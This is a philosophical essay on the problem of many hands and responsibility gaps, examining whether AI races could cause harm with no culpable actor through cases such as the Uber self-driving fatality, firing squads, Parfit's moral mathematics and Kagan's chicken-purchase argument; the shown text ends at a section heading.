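# The problem of many hands and responsibility for AI harms with no culpable actor

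## Responsibility, blame and the problem of many hands

In moral and political philosophy, the problem of many hands concerns harms that many people produce together. Medicine in rivers is an everyday example. Patients take pills that drug companies made and doctors prescribed, and part of the active substance passes through their bodies into the sewers. Treatment plants release water that still contains some of it, in places at levels that could do harm. No one in this chain means to pollute a river, and most of them are doing something useful. *Pharmaceutical Pollution from Human Use and the Polluter Pays Principle* examines which of them ought to bear the cost of putting the situation right, and why.

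The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in a 1980 article about government officials. Philosophers have since applied it to engineering disasters, climate change and computing. It also underlies the claim that some of the gravest harms from artificial intelligence may come from a race between companies or states in which every party has an excuse and no one is culpable. Writers on AI policy discuss such cases as structural risk, which arises from the way a technology and its competitive setting shape incentives, even without malice or malfunction. Whether the claim is true depends on what it takes to be culpable, which is easy to overlook because "responsible" has several meanings.

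### Senses of "responsible"

*The Problem of Many Hands*, from TU Delft OpenCourseWare, uses a hypothetical case for engineering students to show that a person can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A researcher studies the atomic properties of a new fire-resistant material. The director of a fire brigade hires a designer, who makes the material into uniforms for the brigade. The material becomes carcinogenic on contact with washing powder, and the cleaner who washes the uniforms develops cancer and dies.

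All four people, including the cleaner, are causally responsible for the death because their acts helped to cause it. Causal responsibility implies no moral judgment, and even a storm can be causally responsible for a flood. Blameworthiness is a moral judgment that a person deserves blame for something he or she did or failed to do. Accountability is the obligation to answer for what happened. The director may well owe the cleaner's family a full explanation without having done anything wrong. Liability is the duty to make good the loss, for instance by paying compensation, and the brigade could have that duty even if every employee behaved well. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to bring about or prevent something, whoever was at fault before. For example, once the brigade learns what killed the cleaner, somebody there has to withdraw the uniforms.

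*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, sorts the moral senses in much this way. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it classes accountability, blameworthiness and liability as backward-looking, and obligation as forward-looking. It adds a second forward-looking sense, responsibility as a virtue, meaning the disposition to take on obligations voluntarily and with judgment. Usage varies between authors. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, uses "responsibility" for having contributed to an outcome and "accountability" for having to answer for it or face sanctions, and wants the two to go together.

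### The conditions of blame

Blameworthiness is the sense at stake when someone says that a harm has no culpable actor. A person usually has to meet five conditions to deserve blame for a harm:

1. Agency. The person can understand reasons and act on them, as a small child or a storm cannot.
2. Causal contribution. Something the person did or failed to do helped to bring about the harm.
3. Knowledge. The person knew that the harm might follow, or should have known.
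4. A reasonable alternative. The person could have done something else, at a cost one can fairly ask people to bear.
5. Wrongdoing. The person broke a duty, or fell short of a standard that applied.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) treats causal connection, knowledge and freedom to act as the conditions that most analyses share. Writers tend to take agency for granted when the parties are adults, and question it only for companies and machines. Blame also requires wrongdoing. For example, a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky but properly performed operation contributed to the death, knew the risk and could have declined to operate, but does not deserve blame.

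### Thompson's officials

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, criticised the tendency in political ethics to picture a solitary leader agonising over a terrible choice. Governments rarely work like that. Many officials contribute to a policy in many ways, so "it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" for the result (quoted from the essay as reprinted in *The Problem of Many Hands*, 2004). Thompson considered two usual answers to this problem and rejected both.

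The hierarchical answer puts responsibility on whoever is at the top of the chain of authority. But superiors control their subordinates only imperfectly, so the rule blames people for acts they could not control. (This objection appears in Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous student notes whose host does not vouch for their accuracy.) In practice, a political leader who "takes responsibility" also typically suffers little for it, and, as Thompson observes, the gesture often ends the search for the people who made the decisions.

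The collective answer puts responsibility on the organisation, or on everyone in it equally, so either all the members are guilty or all are excused, whatever each of them did. An official who fought a bad policy is then as responsible as the official who pushed it through. Dobel (1988) reports in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's later book on the subject, that Thompson defends the common intuition that the one who fought it is less responsible. The collective answer also still burdens individuals, who bear the consequences when an organisation is penalised and have to carry out its reforms. Thompson doesn't object to fining organisations, but he does object to holding *only* the organisation responsible.

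Thompson proposed applying ordinary personal responsibility with more care. Officials are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions were a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. His basic test of cause is deliberately weak, requiring only that the outcome would not have happened without the person's act or omission. It therefore applies to many people, and to what they did in earlier jobs as well as their current one. In Dobel's account, Thompson thought Abe Beame, mayor of New York during the city's fiscal crisis in the 1970s, was hardly to blame for the measures he had to take as mayor. But Beame had earlier been the city's controller and budget director, and in those posts he had a large share in the accounting practices that led to the crisis.

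Assigning responsibility is then mostly a matter of testing excuses. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, considers the excuse that people in large organisations can offer most often, "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". This is often true, because officials are replaceable, but each substitute could offer the same excuse, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An oil executive need not have foreseen that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure. It is enough that the executive should have known that crews under pressure to finish quickly are likely to cut corners. Officials who plead "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose their options, like Aristotle's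 sea captain who must either throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. They still chose one of those options, so the right question is what else they could realistically have done.

Thompson also recommends describing the harm more narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well.

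He concedes that the faults of everyone involved, added together, still look small compared with the disaster. I would not conclude from this alone that any responsibility is missing.

A driver who glances at a phone may hit nothing or kill five people at a bus stop, so the damage can be far out of proportion to the fault even when only one person acted.

### A definition, and why the problem is a moral one

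Thompson's wording leaves it unclear whether the responsible people are hard to find or do not exist. Later work settled on the stronger reading, that they do not exist. Van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, proposed defining the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. In the 2015 book, van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart define it as a situation in which it is reasonable to hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but not to hold any of the individuals responsible. The definition requires collective responsibility because it would otherwise include natural disasters such as hurricanes, for which no individual is responsible either.

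An outcome like this is awkward for investigators, and it also creates moral problems. It weakens deterrence, because people who share a task are less likely to notice their own part in what goes wrong, and Thompson argues that sanctions lose their force when people could not reasonably think themselves responsible for the conduct being punished. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024), a survey of the philosophical literature, describes victims who cannot get compensation, or even an apology or an explanation, because no one fits the role of the person who owes it. And when the public wants a culprit and there isn't one, someone who could not have prevented the harm may be punished.

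Some remedies don't require blame. Compensation requires only that someone be liable, and an explanation requires only that someone be accountable. Fines can deter a company whether or not philosophers agree that it is a moral agent. Da Silva notes that some philosophers go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist or that they call for any response. If every contributor is innocent, then no one should be blamed, and what remains is to look after the victims and prevent the harm from happening again.

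### Hidden culprits and missing ones

Being unable to tell who is to blame for a harm does not mean that no one is, though people often confuse the two. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, moral responsibility does not disappear in such a case, because many of the people involved could have acted differently. Several people were probably each partly to blame.

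Investigators sometimes choose not to look for culpable individuals. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 stated that it did not aim to assign individual blame, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson thinks that avoiding individual blame also weakened the commission's proposals, because a diagnosis like "failure of imagination" doesn't identify which office needs to change.

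The fire-brigade case involves a death with no culprit, but it is a poor example of the problem of many hands. The researcher, the designer and the director are excused because none of them knew about the washing powder, and their number is irrelevant. Da Silva reports a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, by which a responsibility gap exists only if a single human being who had done everything would have been responsible. If one person had invented the material, sewn the uniforms and washed them, with no way of knowing the danger, that person would be innocent too, and the death would be an accident.

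The result changes if the researcher knows that alkaline substances make the material carcinogenic and the cleaner knows that the powder is alkaline, but neither has any reason to talk to the other. One person who knew both facts would plainly be at fault for carrying on, but when two people each know only one, each has an excuse. Even this verdict is fragile, because in a real brigade people would ask who should have ordered a washing test, and a director who skipped an obvious check is negligent. Cases in which everyone is innocent tend to be described briefly, and adding people's jobs and duties makes their innocence less complete.

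In March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the company's checks and management extremely sloppy, but the courts identified no individual whose fault was serious enough for a fitting penalty. Da Silva calls this kind of mismatch, between the responsibility a harm seems to call for and the amount anyone can properly bear, a responsibility gap. Such a gap can exist even when several people are each a little to blame. Braham and van Hees (2009) are more sceptical. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, they argue that philosophers have been too quick to claim that such shortfalls exist in principle, mainly because of the method they use. The dispute is over whether there are true responsibility voids, outcomes for which the way people's choices combine leaves no individual responsible.

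The kind of group also matters. A ferry company has managers, procedures and a common aim, and may even be a group agent that can itself deserve blame. The patients and doctors along a river, however, have no common aim and no one to decide for them. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart call such a group an occasional collection, and hold that one can still reasonably expect its members to organise when avoiding harm requires it.

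### How everyone can have an excuse

A person is blameworthy only if all five conditions hold for them, but many people's acts can add up to a harm even if each person has an excuse. Suppose traces of a drug from many patients together harm the fish in a river. A different condition fails for each person involved. A patient has no reasonable alternative to treatment, and the doctor has a duty to prescribe it. The operator of the treatment plant may have no equipment that would remove the drug, and a manufacturer forty years ago may not have known that it would persist in water.

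The claim that AI could do great damage with no culpable actor is an argument of this form. An engineer can say that one person's contribution is small, a company can say that its rivals would carry on without it, and a government can say that experts disagree about the danger. Thompson found officials using excuses of these types, and found that many of them fail on inspection. The argument is also hard to establish because it has to hold for every party involved. A single contributor who meets all five conditions defeats it, even if that person deserves blame for only part of the harm.

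## What "no culpable actor" claims about AI risk

The idea of structural risk from AI goes back to a short article by two political scientists, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). It begins with the usual way of sorting AI risks into misuse, such as forging a video to disrupt an election, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and hitting something.

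Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the labels "misuse" and "accident" direct attention to the last step of the causal chain, where a person misused the technology or a system went wrong. People then think of remedies such as ethical guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culpable individuals. The chain is often much longer, with more places to intervene. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to bring about the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue about this, but if it is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as their builders intended.

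Accounts of misuse and accidents also tend to pick out one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, whose better behaviour would have made harm much less likely. A structural account assumes that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche. If one skier stays at home, the next may set it off, so it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

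Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that AI and the circumstances people are in influence each other. AI can change those circumstances, for instance by making it easier to find an enemy's hidden nuclear weapons, which would give even a defensively minded state a reason to strike early in a crisis. Existing incentives can also make AI more dangerous. Their example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected her early enough to stop, although commentators first suspected its vision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

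### Five readings

Someone who concludes that AI could do great damage with "no culpable actor" might mean any of five things:

1. No one intends the harm. In a crisis, for example, each government may want only to protect itself.
2. No one acting alone could prevent it. If one company stopped, its rivals would carry on.
3. No one acts wrongly. Everyone meets the standards that apply to them, like the patients and doctors whose medicines end up in a river.
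4. Some people act wrongly, but all of them have an excuse. A technician disables a safeguard that he had a duty to leave on, because his supervisor lied to him about what it did.
5. Some people are to blame for their own part, but no one is to blame for the whole. Ten workers each skip one check and the plant explodes. Each deserves blame for skipping a check, but perhaps not for the explosion.

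If no one acts wrongly, or if everyone who does has an excuse, then no one is to blame. But someone can be to blame for a harm that no one intended, as when a drunk driver accidentally hits someone. And if people are to blame for their own parts in a harm, then there are culpable actors, and the disagreement is only about how much they are culpable for.

The article supports the first two readings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want more social scientists to work on AI because social scientists study how bad outcomes such as war and climate change can happen without anyone necessarily wanting them. They also say that many significant risks from AI cannot be addressed by one party acting alone. They hedge both claims, adding that some of the same outcomes could be malicious and that only "many" situations are like the avalanche.

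The article contains no argument for the other three. It comes closest to claiming that no one acts wrongly when it remarks that AI could put pressure on "even well-intentioned and competent" decision-makers to make risky choices, but such people can still do wrong. The word "culpable" appears only in the remark about punishing individuals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the pressure on Uber's engineers without claiming that it excused them, and they don't discuss how to divide blame for an outcome among the people who contributed to it. They also list legal liability among the institutions that can change bad incentives, which would be odd if they thought that structural harms left no one to hold liable.

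Later writing on structural risk also stops short of the stronger readings. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Jess Whittlestone and a co-author, discusses scenarios in which companies and states gradually hand control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise stay competitive, and notes that this could happen without malice or incompetence. A commenter on the post lists the legal categories for harmful conduct as intent, oblique intent (harm as a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance one should have known about) and accident. A competent person with no ill will can still be reckless, and the more competent the people running an AI company are, the harder it is to believe that they did not know the risk.

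*The AI risk repository* (2024), a later catalogue of AI risks, similarly describes networks of AI agents that may be "individually safe but collectively dangerous". Even if the danger comes from the network, somebody still decides to connect the agents, and that person may or may not have been careless.

### A firing squad in which every shot would have killed

People can be to blame for a harm that none of them could have prevented alone. Suppose ten marksmen fire at an innocent prisoner at the same moment. Every rifle holds a live round, every shot hits, and any one of the shots would have killed him. The marksmen know all this. None of them could have saved the prisoner by refusing to fire, because the other shots would have killed him at the same moment, but they are still to blame for killing him.

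That can't be right. Each marksman knowingly shot an innocent man, and each shot counts as a cause on the test Thompson proposed for replaceable officials. If one marksman had refused, the other nine would still have killed the prisoner, but the one who refused would not have killed him and could be blamed for far less.

A marksman could be excused for other reasons, for example if an officer had convinced him that the rifles held blanks, or would have shot him too if he refused. These excuses depend on what he knew and what alternatives he had, and they have to be true of him in particular. If the officer deceived only three of the marksmen, the other seven have no excuse.

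It might seem that blame should at least shrink as the squad grows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) separates responsibility from blame with a different squad, in which only one of ten marksmen has live bullets and none of them knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame here is the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what he knew.

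The same definitions can be applied to the squad in which every shot would have killed. In *Responsibility and blame*, the degree of responsibility of someone who helped to cause an outcome is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of changes to other things, such as other people's acts, that would make the outcome depend on what this person did. The other nine marksmen would all have to hold their fire before the tenth man's shot decided whether the prisoner lived, so $k = 9$ and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/10. They know all the facts, so their degree of blame is also 1/10. Even on this measure the blame is divided among them and does not disappear. It is also doubtful that the measure captures how much condemnation someone deserves. A man who knowingly shoots an innocent person does not become ten times less guilty because nine others do it with him.

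The members of a firing squad are to blame for a death that none of them could have prevented alone, but this doesn't show that anyone in an AI race is to blame. A marksman's shot is certain to hit someone who has a right not to be shot, whereas a company that trains an AI model is doing something useful that might contribute to a disaster. Some people who could not have prevented a harm alone are innocent because they had no part in it, like a villager who watches an avalanche.

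### Pressure and fault in the Uber crash

The facts of the Uber crash are more complicated than structural pressure replacing individual fault, and some of them came out only after Zwetsloot and Dafoe had written their article. In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, adopted in November 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time the classification changed, it ignored her previous positions. It therefore could not predict her path, and it registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the car hit her. The commentators who had suspected the car's perception were partly right.

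Engineers had also designed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second, in case the emergency was a false alarm. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still avoid the collision altogether. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

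So someone acting alone could have prevented this harm. Uber could have kept Volvo's system on. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, could have watched the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

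A defender of the structural account could reply that another operator might have done the same. People are very bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and Vasquez had completed this route 73 times. This is a good reason not to put all the blame on her, but it does not excuse Uber, because a company that knows its operators will get distracted can take precautions. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The self-driving unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. After the crash, Uber made several changes that did not require its competitors' agreement. It brought back the second operator, began to monitor operators' attention in real time and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on.

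The pressure on the unit was also real. In 2018, Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees and saw internal documents. According to these sources, the unit's leaders feared that the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project, and they wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride. Some employees got bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. A planning document for a big year-end demonstration allowed only one "bad experience" per ride. Two days after the document went out, several engineers wrote in an email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency.

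Their stated reason was that sudden manoeuvres could be dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this was the whole reason, but the answer matters for blame. An engineer who sincerely believed that the change made the car safer may have made an honest mistake, but one who wanted a smoother ride for the boss was risking other people's lives. The incentives may explain the decision, but they do not settle whether it was excusable. If a haulage company pays its drivers by the delivery and one of them speeds and kills a cyclist, the company is to blame for the incentive and the driver for speeding.

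Whittlestone and her co-author likewise treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, so they can describe the Uber crash as partly an accident and partly the result of bad incentives. (A commenter replied that calling it an accident already lets the engineers off too lightly.)

The causal chain leading to the crash includes more people who might be at fault besides the distracted operator. Supervisors didn't check the recordings, and managers had removed the second operator and set the targets. Some of them had been warned. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes an email, leaked to the press, that had alerted top management to frequent accidents involving the cars. The NTSB does not assign blame, but its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable" and therefore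 not an accident.

The criminal law dealt mainly with the last step in the chain of events. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). In 2019, a county prosecutor had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a corporation. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that the prosecutor's office did not explain its reasons, so the decision is poor evidence that no one at Uber was at fault. Khosrowshahi told employees that "we have screwed up" (Business Insider, *'We have screwed up'*).

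An AI race could still differ from the Uber crash in important ways. Uber could have fixed its own cars, whereas an AI company that does nothing wrong may be able to do little about the risk from its rivals. That alone does not establish any of the stronger readings. If no one acted wrongly, every engineer, executive and official must have met the standards that applied to them. If some people acted wrongly but all of them have an excuse, each must have lacked knowledge, a reasonable alternative or the capacity to act on reasons. If people are to blame for their parts but not for the whole, something about their contributions must prevent the blame from extending to the outcome. Which of these conditions, if any, fail in an AI race, and do they fail for everyone?

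## When each contribution makes almost no difference

Nobody is to blame for a harm they did nothing to bring about, so people in an AI race may start by denying that they contributed. A woman who pays for a chatbot can say the company would have trained the same model without her money, and one of its engineers can say it would have done so without him. If both are right, did either of them contribute to any harm the model causes?

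### Two tests for causes

Thompson's basic test of cause is whether the harm would have happened without the act, which lawyers call the but-for test. It works well when one factory poisons a stream, but it fails when a harm is overdetermined, meaning that several acts together did more than enough to cause it.

Suppose the fish in a lake die if the lake receives 100 kg of a toxin in a week. Three factories, A, B and C, each release 60 kg, so the lake receives 180 kg and the fish die. If any one factory had released nothing, the lake would still have received 120 kg and the fish would still have died. On the but-for test, none of the factories killed the fish. This is plainly wrong, because the fish would be alive if all three factories had released nothing.

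The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which goes back to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, solves this problem. As Braham and van Hees state it, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without the act. The releases from factories A and B form such a set, since together they total 120 kg, enough to kill the fish. Without A's release, the set contains only 60 kg, which is not enough, so A's release was a cause. The same reasoning applies to B and C, and to the ten marksmen, since each man's shot was sufficient by itself.

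Suppose that a small laundry releases 5 kg into the same lake. If we have to count each factory's release as a whole, the factories can supply 60, 120 or 180 kg. Adding 5 kg never turns too little toxin into enough, so the laundry is not a cause. But if we can count part of a release, then A's 60 kg, 35 kg of B's and the laundry's 5 kg make exactly 100 kg, and the laundry is a cause too. Counting parts seems more sensible, because the toxin mixes in the water and it doesn't matter which pipe it came from. But it also makes someone who rinses a single contaminated bottle in the lake a cause. The NESS test can show that a person contributed to a harm, but not that the contribution was big enough to matter.

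Braham and van Hees also argue that the test should apply only to what people actually did. If it also counted plans as acts, it would give the wrong result when one assassin poisons a victim and another plans to shoot the victim only if the poisoning does not happen. The second assassin would be a cause of the death, although he never fired. So a company that would have released a dangerous model if its rival had not done so first has not caused the harm from the rival's model.

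### Parfit's mistakes and Glover's bandits

Even if a tiny contribution is a cause, it may seem too small to be wrong. Philosophers call this the inefficacy argument. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) describes a version in which, if your act makes no difference to the outcome, the outcome gives you no reason to refrain from acting.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) thought that arguments of this kind rest on "mistakes in moral mathematics", of which he listed five. One mistake is to give each member of a group an equal share of what the group does. Suppose four people can save a hundred miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people. On the equal-share view you should join, because your share would be twenty lives. But the four would save the miners without you, so if you join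 them, the ten other people die and no additional miners are saved.

Looking only at the effects of single acts is also a mistake. Parfit's example is like the firing squad but with only two killers, and he says that each acts wrongly because their acts together harm the victim. The group has to be limited, because the victim would also have lived if both killers and Fred Astaire, who was not involved, had acted differently. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the lake there is no single smallest group, since any two of the three factories could have saved the fish. In such cases, Parfit appeals to what the people involved know or have reason to believe.

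Another mistake is to ignore very small chances. Suppose nuclear engineers ignored any risk of one in a million or less, and each critical component had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With 100 reactors and 100 such components in each, there would be a catastrophe about every 100 days. A small chance also matters if it affects many people. If a vote has a one-in-100-million chance of deciding an election in a country of 200 million people, its expected benefit is twice what the average person would gain if the better candidate won.

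The other two mistakes are to ignore effects because they are very small, and to ignore them because no one can notice them. Parfit's examples build on a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover. In Glover's story, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each villager has a hundred beans, and each bandit steals one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone.

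Glover answered that if it takes a hundred such acts to do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it. This works for beans, because each bandit takes a hundred of them in both weeks. It is less clear that pain can be divided this way.

Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each used to have one victim. Each torturer turned the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times, and although no single turn made a noticeable difference, the victim ended up in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks each acts as wrongly as he did before.

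Parfit offers two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. If pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, each torturer adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand people, which comes to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one. If it can't, he acts wrongly because he knows he belongs to a group that together causes great suffering.

To compare the explanations, Parfit supposes that only one torturer turns up for work, on a day when the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses the button once. If that is wrong, it must be because of his own tiny effects, since no one else is torturing anybody. Parfit is inclined to think it is wrong, but he knows many people who disagree, so he prefers to appeal to what groups do together.

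### One purchase in twenty-five

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to address this problem without appealing to groups. He defends consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, and argues that most acts that seem to make no difference have a small chance of making a big one.

His main example is buying a chicken from a butcher who orders them in crates of 25. The butcher doesn't notice single sales, but whenever he has sold another 25 chickens he orders another crate, and the farm raises and kills 25 more. Call the suffering of one factory-farmed chicken one unit of harm. A shopper who has no idea how many chickens the butcher will sell has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so the expected harm of buying one is

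$$\frac{1}{25}\times 25+\frac{24}{25}\times 0=1$$

The expected harm is the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken for every chicken he sold. The size of the crate doesn't change this, because a crate of 100 instead of 25 would make the chance four times smaller and the harm four times bigger.

Kagan explains that a customer's purchase makes a difference only when the butcher's total sales for the day are a multiple of 25. In that case every customer makes a difference, not just the 25th. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, he orders two crates. The 50th customer triggered the second order, but if she had not bought a chicken, the next customer's purchase would have triggered it instead, so none of the 67 customers made a difference. If he sells exactly 50, all 50 made a difference, because with 49 sales he would have ordered only one crate. A shopper with no special information should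 put the chance that the total is a multiple of 25 at 1 in 25.

Kagan admits an exception. If you somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, the expected harm of your purchase would be zero, and a consequentialist would not object to it.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that something like this exception is normal. It's enough to have good evidence that sales will be far from the number that triggers a change, even if you don't know the exact total. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. The chance that a given purchase brings the total to exactly 18,001 is far below the 1 in 5,000 that would make its expected effect one extra T-shirt.

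Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the T-shirt suddenly becomes fashionable, in which case Richard could sell any number up to 100,000. The chance of selling exactly 18,001 is then one in ten million. Since the trigger leads to 5,000 extra T-shirts, one purchase has an expected effect of

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\times 5{,}000=\frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

of a T-shirt. Kagan's method would have given one.

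Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain buffers that work the same way. Shops throw out some meat or sell it for dog food, so one more sale may just mean slightly less waste. Ranchers respond to a bad market partly by feeding their cattle less, instead of raising fewer.

Even with a buffer, if shoppers together cause the suffering of millions of chickens, then some purchases between zero and the current total must have made a very large difference. Budolfson's argument therefore only helps people who have reason to think that the total is far from a trigger. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), doubts that we usually have such reason. This disagreement is about facts, such as how butchers order chickens, which can differ between markets.

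A further objection is that some harms have no trigger, but Kagan denies this. Suppose a torture machine has a thousand switches, and the victim can never feel the difference that one switch makes. With no switches on, he says he is not in pain. Since one more switch never changes how he feels, it never changes his answer, so he will say the same with all thousand on, even though he is then in agony. Kagan concludes that at least one switch must make a difference the victim can feel.

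The philosopher Julia Nefsky challenged this in a 2011 reply to Kagan, and Budolfson thinks her objections are important. One weakness of Kagan's argument is that a change in someone's answer need not reflect a change in what he feels. If you watch a man lose his hair one strand at a time and have to keep saying whether he is bald, you will switch from "no" to "yes" at some point, but you may not see any difference after that strand falls. The torture victim's answer could change in the same arbitrary way. If so, there may be no switch that causes a big increase in pain, and the expected-harm calculation would have no large harm to multiply by its probability.

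### Helping and taking part

Nefsky's solution, summarised in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), is that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it makes no difference to it. She thinks some causal contributions help by making progress towards the outcome, while others are superfluous.

One of Parfit's examples shows why this distinction is attractive. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among the men. No man can notice the thousandth of a pint he gets from any one person, but the people who fill the cart clearly help. If you then pour another pint into the full cart, a pint overflows down a drain. Some of your water may reach the men, but you haven't helped them.

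Nefsky's condition for helping is roughly that, when you act, the outcome could still fail to come about for lack of enough acts like yours. Pouring a pint into a half-empty cart meets this condition, but pouring one into a full cart doesn't. Likewise, a torturer helps to cause the suffering if it is still possible that too few others will take part.

Critics doubt that helping in this sense gives anyone a reason to act. If your pint relieves nobody's thirst, it is unclear why it should matter that it "helped". *What is the point of helping?* (2019) argues that even if we sometimes have a reason to act when we seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the one Nefsky identifies. Asker's *The problem of collective impact* (2023) argues that the helping account fails by Nefsky's own standards for a solution.

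It is also unclear how much Nefsky's account adds to Kagan's. If an outcome could still fail to happen because too few people act as you do, there is usually some chance that your act will tip the balance, and Kagan's calculation already explains why you should care. Nefsky's account matters most in cases with no trigger, which would include the torture machine if Kagan is wrong about it.

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a wrong that others commit are accountable for it, whatever difference they made. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. The city would still have burned if any one airman had stayed behind, but each intended to do his part in burning it.

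One objection is that refusing to take part may achieve nothing. Chappell, in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), says that if everyone else is certain to bring about the harm whatever you do, a gesture of cooperation is pointless and the fault lies with them. This may be right about what you have reason to do, but Kutz's claim is about blame, and the marksmen are to blame even though refusing would have achieved nothing. Budolfson agrees that joining a group assault is wrong even if it makes no difference, because it violates the victim's rights. His own objection concerns acts like shopping, which seem to violate nobody's rights.

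Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, makes a more serious objection to a newer view that also appeals to participation. She thinks we need to explain how one person's act matters to the outcome before we can add other moral considerations. If buying a chicken does nothing for or against any chicken, it is hard to see why "taking part" in the chicken industry would be bad. Kutz's view is more convincing for a bombing raid, where people carry out a shared plan with a destructive aim, than for customers who have never met.

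### A subscription, an engineer's work and a model release

An AI company's customers, engineers and executives can each say that they made no difference. This defence is plausible for the ordinary customer, weak for the engineer and hopeless for the company.

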